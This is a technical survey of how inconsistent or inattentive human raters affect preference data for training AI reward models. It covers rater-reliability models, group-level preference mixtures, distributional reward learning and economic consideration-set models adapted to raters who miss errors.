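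The researchers used a language model to represent each prompt as a list of numbers and measured the similarity of two prompts by the cosine of the angle between their lists. They then paired scores that the same rater had given to similar prompts, with a cosine of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in the harm data, which contain no exact repeats. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in the harm data. The median rater's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in the harm data.

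These figures probably overstate how often people change their minds. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, so in more than half of the pairs the rater was scoring two different answers. A robustness check on a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs found a rate of 55%, which suggests the result depends heavily on what counts as a repeat.

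The 673 pairs in the harm data come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven differed in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked for a much more graphic story about children hurting a cat than the other did. A stricter count, limited to differences of more than 30 points on the three equivalent pairs and more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the other four, gives 78 inconsistent cases, or 11.6%.

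One of the equivalent pairs consisted of two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The first involved overriding "boron control systems" and "ignoring alarms", and the second involved manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first at 100 and the second at 0. About 24% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

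Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the reactor scores as preferences that raters constructed from surface wording. It seems at least as likely that the raters lacked technical knowledge, since a person may understand what it means to ignore an alarm without knowing what boron does in a reactor. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that raters may lack the expertise to judge such prompts. Repeating the exact prompt might never have revealed this problem, because a rater could have misunderstood the same words both times. Rewording a prompt can therefore expose some stable misunderstandings that repetition misses.

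### Classifying 44 changed scores

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it were the same. This left 44 cases, with differences of 15 to 90 points (average 35). They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts such as careless reading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

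The researchers classified each case by considering the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such an exchange. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. This result follows partly from their method, because they had treated generic content as a reason to doubt that a preference existed.

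Other labels are open to dispute. One rater scored an accurate answer to "Can you bury a geocache?" at 89 and later at 15. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because the answer had no fault to explain the drop. But the rater may have misread the answer the second time or come to believe it was wrong, and either would be a misunderstanding. PRISM raters also scored answers during conversations, so the same text may have deserved different scores in different contexts.

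Ghafouri and colleagues accept that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that they can't tell from behaviour alone what a rater was thinking. They examined only cases where the score had changed, so the 57% labelled non-attitudes is a share of 44 inconsistencies, not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

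Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects collective judgments of harm. Because they had no exact repeats, they sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they compared the variance of scores within a theme with the variance in random sets of that rater's scores. They counted a high ratio of the first to the second as inconsistency.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. The abstract mistakenly presents this gap as the shift caused by filtering out the less consistent half. If the halves contributed equal numbers of scores, filtering would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

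They also simulated panels of five raters that decided by majority whether a prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 prompts flip when the panels come only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they come only from the less consistent half. Some of these may be close calls that almost any change in the panel would reverse.

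A value difference could also look like inconsistency on Ghafouri's measure. A rater who thinks any prompt about self-harm is dangerous will give similar scores throughout that theme. Another rater may look at the details of each request and score a question about warning signs far below a request for methods. The second rater would have a higher ratio and probably a lower average score, without having changed their mind. Excluding that rater would remove a considered view and make the panel stricter.

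### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain all of them, though a rater who passes an attention check can still overlook a wrong year a few minutes later.

Rater errors average out over many votes only if they are equally likely to favour either answer, which is not the case if raters who miss the year mostly choose F. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the difference in harm scores as evidence of such a bias, but this evidence depends on their indirect measure of inconsistency. They agree that the effect on trained models is still unknown, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting raters in this way improves a reward model.

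Repeating items can be inexpensive. In one example, repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 judgments adds 500 judgments, or $250 at 50 cents each. The suggested 15 to 20 repeats per rater would give a rough idea of how consistent each person is, but little information about any single comparison.

Ghafouri and colleagues take most seriously the objection that statisticians can already handle noisy raters, for example by estimating a reliability score for each one. They answer that a rater with no opinion and a rater whose opinion depends on the wording need different remedies, and that a single scale of noise doesn't distinguish between them. A reliability score based on repeats would also fail in the Moon landing example, because a rater who always believes the wrong date would get a perfect score.

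## Models that estimate how reliable each rater is

Comparing a rater's answers to repeated questions shows only whether she is consistent. An older approach compares raters with one another and treats those who tend to agree with the rest as more reliable. It doesn't require repeated questions or an answer key, but it assumes that every question has one right answer.

### Estimating answers and error rates together

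Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed their method for patient records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the true entry. The method alternates between estimating each observer's error rates from the probable true answers and using those error rates to update the probable answers. Analysts usually take the majority answer as the first estimate.

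Suppose three raters compare two answers, C and F, and their accuracies are currently estimated at 90%, 60% and 60%. The first rater votes for C and the other two vote for F. These votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if C is right and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if F is right. With no prior reason to favour either answer, C is right with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though it lost the vote. The method then sets each rater's estimated accuracy to the average probability that her votes were right. This pair contributes 0.8 to the first rater's average and 0.2 to each of the others'. The method repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

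Agreement can replace an answer key if raters err independently and are equally accurate whichever answer is right. Let p be a rater's accuracy and a = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for someone tossing a coin and −1 for someone who is always wrong. The rate at which two raters agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, equals the product of their a's. Three raters give three products, so

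a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃)

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the products a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a₁² is 0.64, and rater 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The agreement rates are consistent with both, because reversing the signs of a₁, a₂ and a₃ together leaves every product the same. Analysts choose between the two by assuming that most raters do better than chance.

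The assumption that raters make errors independently is doubtful when errors are easy to miss, because many raters miss the same ones. If most raters overlook wrong dates, the method labels the answers containing them as correct and assigns a low accuracy to the rater who checked the dates. A few test questions with known answers would reveal this problem.

### Two kinds of unreliable rater

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, set out two ways to add reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. Let Δ be the gap between the scores of C and F, which all raters share, and let σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) be the usual Bradley–Terry probability of choosing C. In the first form, rater k reports a vote that follows the shared scores with probability q and reverses it otherwise:

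P(k chooses C) = q·σ(Δ) + (1 − q)·σ(−Δ)

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, uses this form. A q near 1 means a reliable rater, 1/2 a random one, and 0 a rater who reliably reports the opposite. The second form multiplies the score gap by a weight α, which can be negative:

P(k chooses C) = σ(α·Δ)

Here a positive α means that the rater follows the shared scores, 0 means that she votes at random, and a negative α means that she votes against them. The two forms describe different failings, as a rater with q = 0.8 and a rater with α = 0.5 illustrate:

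| Score gap in favour of C | Standard model | q = 0.8 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 60% | 56% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

The rater with q = 0.8 gets a fifth of even the obvious comparisons wrong, like someone who sometimes clicks the wrong button. The rater with α = 0.5 often gets close comparisons wrong but rarely errs when the difference is large. A rater who consistently reads the scale backwards has a q near 0 or a negative α.

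Both forms give each rater a single number for reliability. Liu and colleagues point out that a rater may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, and they describe newer models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

### Overlap and a reliable majority

Suppose one rater has judged only history answers and another only recipes. Doubling every score gap among the history answers and halving the first rater's reliability α would not change any predicted vote, so we can't tell from the votes whether she is a careful judge of answers close in quality or a careless judge of answers far apart in quality.

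Hosseini and colleagues prove that overlap solves this problem for the model with signed weights. A chain of comparisons must connect all the answers, and a chain of shared comparisons must connect all the raters with nonzero weights. Each shared comparison must also involve two answers with different scores. Unlimited votes then determine the scores and weights, except that the votes fit equally well if an analyst adds a constant to all the scores, multiplies the scores by a positive constant and divides the weights by it, or reverses the signs of all the scores and weights. Fixing the largest weight at 1 settles the scale, and adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the ranking. Reversing the signs does reverse the ranking, and even unlimited votes can't show which direction is correct.

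In practice, the algorithm follows the majority. Hosseini and colleagues simulated four experts and started all the scores at zero. The algorithm recovered the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one who voted in reverse, but never with one reliable expert and three reversed ones. In a larger test with ten experts, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when there were equal numbers of each.

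When the majority is reliable, reversed votes are useful. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four experts voted in reverse. Training that trusted all four equally almost never succeeded, while training with signed weights succeeded about 85% of the time. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, shows that the best weight for a vote is log(p/(1 − p)) when raters have known accuracy p and err independently. Someone who is right 30% of the time is therefore as useful as someone who is right 70% of the time, once the analyst flips her votes. Li estimated accuracy from benchmark questions with known answers, which also show whether a rater's votes need flipping.

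### When the minority wants something else

Suppose that 100 raters judge many pairs like F and C, where one answer is accurate and plain and the other is warm with a small error. All the raters notice the errors. Seventy prefer accuracy, thirty prefer warmth, and each rater votes according to their preference 90% of the time.

The accurate answers receive 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the votes, so the standard Bradley–Terry model gives them a lead of 0.66 in log-odds. A model with signed weights gives the seventy raters who favour accuracy a weight of 1 and the thirty who favour warmth a weight of −1. This flips the thirty's votes, so 90% of all votes now favour accuracy and the lead grows to 2.20. The model with q has the same effect because it gives the thirty a q near 0. Both models therefore count the minority's votes for warmth as evidence for accuracy.

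The same votes could have come from thirty raters who prefer accurate answers but read the scale backwards, in which case the model is right to flip their votes. Or all the raters might value accuracy, but seventy hold false beliefs that make the erroneous answers look right, while thirty know the facts. The majority would then prefer the erroneous answers, and the model would flip the votes of the only raters who had understood. A model with one shared score can separate error from values only under the assumption that informed raters all rank the answers the same way.

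A developer can test part of this assumption by adding comparisons that leave no room for taste, such as C against gibberish. Raters who read the scale backwards will choose the gibberish, while those who like warmth will choose C. But refitting the same model with these comparisons included could cause it to treat the thirty raters' answers as noise. If clear pairs make up half the data, and the thirty agree with the majority on 90% of those and 10% of the contested ones, their agreement averages 50% and the model gives them a weight of about 0. A model in which reliability varies by type of prompt could instead give their answers positive weight on the clear pairs and negative weight on the contested ones.

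The thirty raters agree with one another, and their disagreement with the majority depends on what the answers are like. If asked again, each would switch on 18% of pairs, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. These patterns would count against random error, but not against a stable false belief. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that where legitimate values differ, flipping a dissenter's votes could override valid preferences.

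*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related method, which estimates scores and raters' competence together, is robust to both spammers and adversarial workers. In the Moon-landing case, the "adversarial" rater that such a method guards against could be someone who likes friendly answers.

### An error that has nothing to do with values

Some errors are easier to separate from values. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) looked for raters who favour one side of the screen. They modelled each judgment as the difference between the two items' scores, which are the same for all raters, plus a constant for the rater's bias toward the left side and random error. If the developer places answers on the left or right at random, a careful rater's choices shouldn't depend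 on the side.

In one dataset of comparisons of people's ages, one rater clicked left 63 times and never right. Another clicked left 90 times and right 270 times, which would be harder to spot by eye. In simulations with 150 raters, 50 of them biased, the method found nearly all 50. About 10% of the raters it flagged were unbiased, which matched the intended error rate.

This method separates error from values by assuming that raters don't care which side an answer is on. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, meaning that the side can affect a rater's mistakes but not her preferences. The assumption would fail if, for example, the developer had usually put the warmer answer on the left, which would be visible in the placement records. The method can't detect that a rater missed the wrong year in F, because the error is there whichever side F is on.

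### Letting groups have their own scores

A model needs more than one ranking to represent different values. *NUTMEG* (2025) keeps Dawid and Skene's idea of a true answer but allows each subpopulation of raters to have its own. Its simulated test divided 150 raters into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%. The two groups had different true answers to divisive questions and the same answers to the rest. Each rater had a "spamming rate", the probability of ignoring their group's answer.

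A mixture of Bradley–Terry models does something similar for comparisons. If group g makes up a share w of the raters and has its own score gap Δ, then

P(C chosen over F) = the sum over groups of w·σ(Δ)

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a developer treats raters with different preferences as one person, the resulting model can produce something none of them likes. In one simulation, one person liked iced coffee and another liked hot coffee. A model trained this way on their combined choices produced lukewarm coffee, which neither liked. In a similar test, one simulated rater favoured short sentences and another favoured long ones, and the model produced many medium-length sentences.

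Records of who cast each vote make the groups easier to find. In the example of 70 raters who prefer accuracy and 30 who prefer warmth, a new rater might choose warmth in three of four comparisons. Those votes have probability 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729 for a member of the warmth group and 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009 for a member of the accuracy group. Given the groups' sizes, the probability that she belongs to the warmth group is 0.97. The algorithm uses such probabilities to re-estimate each group's scores, then assigns the raters again. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the coffee drinkers without the raters' identities, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

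These models treat a disagreement as a difference in values if a group of raters shares it, and as an error if one rater departs from the group. They can therefore classify a shared mistake as a shared value. If thirty raters wrongly learned from the same film that an event happened in 1968, the models will group them together and treat their preference for that date as a value. Telling the raters the right year would reveal the mistake if the group then disappeared.

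### Choosing one answer out of three

If each rater casts only one vote, comparisons between two answers may not reveal the groups at all. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a simple example. Suppose that a rater's score for an answer is β times its warmth. Half the raters have a positive β, and the other half have the same number with a minus sign. For two answers that differ in warmth by d, the share choosing the warmer one is

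½·σ(βd) + ½·σ(−βd) = ½

The two probabilities always sum to 1, so every comparison splits evenly. The same would happen if β were 0 and nobody cared about warmth.

Now suppose each rater picks the best of three answers, with warmth −1, 0 and 1. If β is 2 for half the raters and −2 for the rest, 44% choose the coldest answer, 12% the middle one and 44% the warmest. If nobody cares about warmth, each answer gets a third of the choices. The middle answer's small share therefore distinguishes divided raters from indifferent ones.

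Chidambaram and colleagues apply a general theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. With unlimited raters, one choice per rater from three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of β, even if β is a list of weights on many features. The theorem assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary enough, that raters' weights don't affect which answers they see, and that extreme weights are sufficiently rare. The third option must be another answer, not an abstain button.

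The alternative is to collect many varied comparisons from each rater, at least as many as there are features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA. Few raters would have the patience for that many comparisons, and a single vote on each pair would still give only a rough estimate of the choice probabilities.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each made one choice. For the opposite personalities, models trained on three-way choices predicted preferences with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairs. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models given everyone's personality reached 71% to 77%, so a large gap remained in practice even though the preferences are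 identifiable in theory.

The theorem identifies how much weight raters' choices place on each feature, but not the reason for that weight. A rater who never notices wrong dates and a rater who notices them but doesn't care both have a weight of 0 on accuracy. Treating the weights as values assumes that every rater noticed the features. A developer could test this assumption by pointing out the errors and checking whether the weight on accuracy rises.

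Training remains difficult even with complete information about the groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers a dataset in which every type of user judges every pair of responses. With more than three types, a method that trains the language model directly on the votes must discard every comparison on which the types disagree to reliably find the best policy for the average user. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the models' scores avoids discarding these comparisons.

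### Giving each answer a range of scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes a method that doesn't sort raters into groups. For each answer, the model estimates a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version, this is a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, and

P(C chosen over F) = Φ( (r(C) − r(F)) / √(s(C)² + s(F)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide curve means that something outside the data strongly affects how people judge the answer.

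The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without labels. The drop showed that information was missing, but the extra spread came from different instructions rather than from personal values or mistakes.

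Knowing the spread can be useful even when its cause is unclear. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The same rule would lower F's score if raters disagreed about it, whether the disagreement came from raters missing the date or from raters liking the warmth.

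*Distributional Preference Learning* counts both irrational choices and diverse preferences as "hidden context", so the model does not separate error from values. A developer who reads the spread as a diversity of values is assuming that raters understood the answers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids the opposite mistake of treating its fitted noise scale as a measure of rater error, since people may disagree because the task is vague or their preferences differ.

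The paper on distributional learning also proves that no method can always use comparisons to recover even the ranking of options by average value. Its example is a chatbot for college applicants, where most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else, its average value is 1.2 points. But 80% of the votes go against including it, and the votes don't record how strongly each person feels.

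### What two anchor questions add

Another problem with the bell-curve model is that comparisons can't identify how good an answer is in absolute terms or how widely opinions of it vary. This is because doubling every mean and standard deviation, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all the vote shares unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this and solve the problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*.

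Their solution is to ask two questions about each answer separately, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Each question corresponds to a fixed threshold, t₁ or t₂, on the scale of scores. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that match the shares of people who say yes. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = t₁ + s·z₁

In the Moon-landing example, we can set the thresholds at 0 and 1. If 97.7% of raters call C acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 0, so C has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 1. If 65.5% call F acceptable and 39.5% call it good, F has a standard deviation of about 1.5 and a mean of about 0.6. The formula for comparisons then predicts that 40% of raters choose F, which matches the observed share. Unlike the comparison, the anchor questions show that opinions of F vary about three times as much as opinions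 of C.

This result assumes that raters' opinions of F follow a bell curve. Two questions will always produce some mean and standard deviation, even if raters either love F or hate it. A third question with a different threshold would test the fit, as would comparing the votes with those predicted from the anchor answers. In their experiments on real datasets, Fang and colleagues derived the anchor labels from scores by other reward models or language-model judges, so the labels may not reflect the same range of opinion as the human votes.

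The anchor questions also don't show why opinions of F vary. Some raters may notice the wrong year and call F unacceptable, while others miss it and call F good. Or all the raters may notice the error but disagree about how much it matters to a nine-year-old. Both cases can produce the same two percentages, and therefore the same mean and standard deviation.

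## Consideration-set models: preferences when something goes unnoticed

A shopper who never buys a certain brand may dislike it, or may never have noticed it on the shelf. Economists study this with consideration-set models, in which a person notices some of the options on offer (their consideration set) and picks the one they like best among those. A purchase therefore depends on both liking and noticing, much as a vote for F does, and economists have worked out which data can separate the two.

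### What happens when an option disappears

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that a person notices each option with a fixed probability, whatever else is on the menu. The person has one ranking of the options and picks the highest-ranked one they notice. If they notice none, they take a default option, such as buying nothing.

Suppose a canteen customer prefers soup to sandwiches but notices the soup on 30% of days and the sandwiches on 80%. She buys soup on 30% of days, a sandwich on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and nothing on 14%. We can't infer her taste from those three figures alone, because a customer who prefers sandwiches would buy the same amounts if she noticed the sandwiches on 56% of days and the soup on 68%.

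Removing an option can show which one a customer prefers. In this model, it raises the share of every option ranked below the removed one and leaves the share of every better option unchanged. On days without sandwiches, the first customer still buys soup 30% of the time, but on days without soup, her sandwich purchases rise to 80%. She therefore prefers soup, although she buys sandwiches almost twice as often when both are available.

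With three options, the analyst can work out attention without knowing the ranking. The 2012 working paper by Manzini and Mariotti gives a formula that uses only how often people take the default. If N(a, b) is the share who choose nothing when a and b are on offer, then

probability of noticing a = 1 − √( N(a, b) · N(a, c) / N(b, c) )

If the canteen also sells a salad that the customer notices half the time, the three default shares are 0.14 for soup and sandwiches, 0.35 for soup and salad, and 0.10 for sandwiches and salad. The formula gives the correct value for soup, 1 − √0.49 = 0.3.

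Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices from every possible menu identify both the ranking and the attention probabilities. The result requires those probabilities to stay the same from menu to menu. If they can vary freely with the menu, the model fits any data. Pairwise preference data also lack the variation in menus that the result needs, since every menu contains two answers and raters usually have no default option.

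### Weaker assumptions about attention

In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019) drop the fixed probabilities and assume only "monotonic attention", meaning that removing an option never makes a person less likely to consider a set that didn't contain it. If removing b makes a person less likely to choose a, they must prefer a to b, because the lost choices can only come from occasions when they considered both and picked a. When no removal has this effect, we can infer nothing about preferences from the data.

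One of their examples shows how stronger assumptions can produce a wrong ranking. An online customer likes product c best, then a, then b, but c often appears too far down the search results for her to see. An established model of attention fits her choices but wrongly ranks c last. Under monotonic attention, the analyst reaches the correct but much less informative conclusion that she prefers a to b, because a's share drops from 50% to 15% when b is unavailable.

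Monotonic attention alone can't reveal a preference between two answers, because removing F leaves C as the only choice and C's share can't fall. Cattaneo and colleagues add an assumption that uses a threshold φ of at least one half. If the probability of considering both options is at least (1 − φ)/φ times the probability of considering either one alone, then anyone who picks an option more often than φ prefers it. With φ = 1/2, a person must consider both answers at least as often as C alone or F alone, and a 60% share for C would reveal a preference for C. With φ = 2/3, they need to consider both only half as often as either one alone, but a 60% share is then too low to reveal a preference.

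This reasoning applies to one person's repeated choices, or to a group whose members differ only in what they notice. Using it on the votes of 100 raters would assume that they all have the same values. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) lets preferences vary between people and correlate with attention, as they would if raters who care about dates check them more often. The model requires the mix of preferences to be the same for every menu and attention to be monotonic among people who share the same preferences. Either requirement alone is compatible with any data, but together they rule some data out, as long as the analyst sees choices from several menus.

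### Attention that depends on a price

Prices can take the place of changing menus. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) studies people who already have a product, such as an insurance plan, and may keep it without looking at alternatives. An earlier draft (Abaluck and Adams, 2017) works through the case of two products.

Let p₀ be the price of the default plan and p₁ the price of its rival. A share A of customers pays attention to both plans, and A depends on p₀ because a price rise can prompt people to look around. The rest keep the default. If D* and R* are the shares of attentive customers who choose the default and the rival, the overall shares are

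D = (1 − A) + A·D*

R = A·R*

Attentive customers care only about the difference between the two prices. Raising the default's price by a dollar therefore gains the rival as many of them as the default would gain if the rival's price rose by a dollar. In symbols, ∂R*/∂p₀ = ∂D*/∂p₁. The overall shares respond as follows, where A′ is the change in attention per dollar:

∂R/∂p₀ = A·∂R*/∂p₀ + A′·R*

∂D/∂p₁ = A·∂D*/∂p₁

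Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A′·R*, which equals (A′/A)·R. Dividing by R gives

A′/A = (1/R) · (∂R/∂p₀ − ∂D/∂p₁)

Everything on the right is observable. Suppose the rival has 20% of customers. Raising the default's price by a dollar increases the rival's share by 0.5 percentage points, but raising the rival's price by a dollar increases the default's share by only 0.3 points. Dividing the 0.2-point gap by the rival's 20% share gives 1%, so each extra dollar on the default's price increases attention by 1% of its current level.

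To get the level itself, the analyst adds up these rates over all higher default prices and assumes that everybody pays attention when the price is high enough:

A(p₀) = exp( −∫ (A′/A) dp ), integrated from p₀ to infinity

If the 1% rate falls steadily to zero over the next $100, the integral is 0.5 and A is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. The rival's share among attentive customers is then 20/61, about 33%, so more people would choose it if they looked.

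The derivation depends on these assumptions:

- Attentive people choose as a standard random-utility model predicts. Their choice shares change smoothly with prices, an equal rise in all prices changes nothing, and a dollar matters equally whichever product it is added to.
- Prices are unrelated to people's unobserved reasons for liking a product.
- Everyone considers the default, and inattentive people always keep it.
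- Attention depends on the default's price but not the rival's. With several rivals, it may depend on some of their prices but not all.
- Unobserved influences on attention are uncorrelated with unobserved influences on preferences.
- Everyone pays attention when the default's price is extreme.
- The analyst knows the choice shares and their responses over the whole range of prices. If attention follows a logistic curve, two default prices are enough.
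- Anyone who considers a product sees all its relevant features.

Researchers can test some of these assumptions with the data. For example, if everybody pays attention at very high default prices, the two cross-responses should be equal at those prices.

### A lab test and Medicare plans

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related model, in which people notice each product with a separate probability that depends on its own price. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and had them choose 50 times among random subsets of ten goods from the university bookstore, at random prices. Expensive goods appeared on screen more often. The researchers then used only the 7,450 choices, without the record of what had been on screen, to try to recover the students' preferences and each good's chance of appearing.

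The estimated effect of price on utility was −0.054 per dollar in a standard model that assumed all ten goods were always available, and −0.173 with the true menus. Students often bought expensive goods, so the first estimate made it seem that they hardly minded high prices. The consideration-set model gave −0.196 or −0.157, depending on the estimation method. It also gave 0.137 or 0.133 for the effect of price on a good's chance of appearing, close to the 0.15 that the researchers had built in.

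The test shows that the method can work on real people's preferences when attention follows the assumed rule. Since the researchers decided which goods appeared, it doesn't show that people's own attention follows that rule.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied Medicare Part D, the drug insurance program for older Americans. Of the 79,286 people in their sample, 93.7% kept the previous year's plan. People's decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to the premiums of rival plans. The model would predict this pattern if many people considered other plans only when their own got worse.

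If everyone considered every plan, the cost of getting used to a new one would have to be $1,224 to explain why so few people switched. Allowing for inattention reduced the estimate to $287. Only about 15% of people considered any plan other than their own in a given year, and the average person considered 1.97 plans out of about 12.

The two explanations have different consequences for policy. Suppose the government moved everyone to the cheapest plan and let them switch back. Under full attention, they would all return to their old plans, and the policy would achieve nothing. In the model with inattention, 96% of those moved would stay, and the average benefit would be $46. Moving only people whose savings exceeded the cost of getting used to a new plan would benefit each of them by $400 to $500. Nobody recorded which plans these people had looked at, so these estimates depend more on the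 assumptions than the lab results do.

### From missed products to missed flaws

A rater has both answers on screen, so what she misses is a feature of one of them. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's model doesn't cover inattention to features, which they leave for future work. The following adaptation to preference data is new and doesn't come from these papers.

Let h be the severity of a flaw in F, w the weight that raters put on it, and s the sum of F's other advantages over C, such as warmth. The choice curve G turns F's net advantage into a probability of choosing F. If a share a of raters notices the flaw, then

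P(F) = a·G(s − w·h) + (1 − a)·G(s)

Suppose a developer tests versions of F with errors of different severity, all equally easy to miss. With the Bradley–Terry curve for G and w·h = 3.26 for the original wrong year, the votes might look like this:

| Error in F | Votes for F |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Half as severe as the original | 58% |
| The original wrong year | 40% |
| Twice as severe | 32% |
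| Far more severe | 32% |

The first row gives G(s) = 0.8. As the error gets worse, raters who respond to it stop choosing F, while those who ignore it still choose F 80% of the time. A plateau of 0.32 therefore means that 0.32/0.8 = 40% of raters ignore the error. This group only partly overlaps with the 40% who voted for the original F. Of every 100 raters, the 40 who ignore the error cast 32 votes for the original F, and the other 60 cast 8.

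Raters may ignore the error because they didn't notice it or because they don't care. Let c be the share of noticing raters who care, and let w be zero for the rest. The equation becomes

P(F) = a·c·G(s − w·h) + (1 − a·c)·G(s)

Because a and c appear only as a product, we can learn only that a·c = 0.6, even from votes at every severity. The votes would be the same if 60% of raters noticed and all of them cared, if everyone noticed and 60% cared, or if 75% noticed and 80% of those cared.

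The developer needs to know why 40% of raters ignored the error. If they all missed it, and would mind it as much as the others do, only 8 in 60 informed raters, or about 13%, would choose F. If they all saw it and didn't care, 40% of informed raters would choose F.

Worse errors are usually easier to spot, which changes the calculation. If F dated the Moon landing to 1492, almost everyone would notice, much as everyone is supposed to look around when their insurance plan becomes extremely expensive. A plateau of 32% would then mean that 40% of raters really don't care about such an error. But a rater who objects to 1492 may still tolerate 1968, so we can't use extreme errors to learn how many raters mind small ones.

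### When cross-responses stay equal

Unequal cross-responses revealed inattention in the insurance model, but they may not do so here. Suppose both answers can contain errors, of severity h_F and h_C, and a share a of raters notices errors in either answer. Then

P(F) = a·G(s − w·h_F + w·h_C) + (1 − a)·G(s)

Let g be the slope of G at s − w·h_F + w·h_C. Making C's error slightly worse raises F's share by a·w·g per unit of severity, and making F's error slightly worse raises C's share by the same amount. These two effects might be 6 percentage points each if 60% of raters notice errors, in which case they would be 10 points each if everyone did. The effects are equal in both cases, so a test for asymmetry would not detect that 40% of raters had overlooked the errors in the first case. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl note that the same is true of products when consideration doesn't depend on their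 features.

The responses would differ if noticing depended on how severe the error in one answer was, or if errors were harder to notice in warm prose than in plain prose. Values could also make them differ, so an asymmetry would not prove inattention, just as symmetry doesn't rule it out. A dollar costs the same whichever insurance plan it is added to, but a rater may think a wrong date is worse in a plain list of facts than in a bedtime story.

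### Features that people have to look up

*A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models* (Abaluck and Compiani, 2020; extended in the published version by Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang, 2026) describes a method closer to the case of a missed error. In one example, shoppers see the prices of laptops in a list but have to open each product's page to find its shipping speed, and many don't. An analyst who compares how strongly choices respond to price and to shipping speed will therefore underestimate how much shoppers value fast shipping.

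The researchers assume that shoppers open the more promising pages first, decide whether to continue by comparing the next laptop with the best one found so far, and buy the best one they have checked. Opening a page fully reveals the shipping speed, which the analyst also knows. Only shoppers who open the page of the fastest-shipping laptop respond to its shipping speed. These shoppers also buy the laptop that suits them best, since any better one would have looked more promising and they would have opened it already. The analyst can therefore treat their choices as fully informed.

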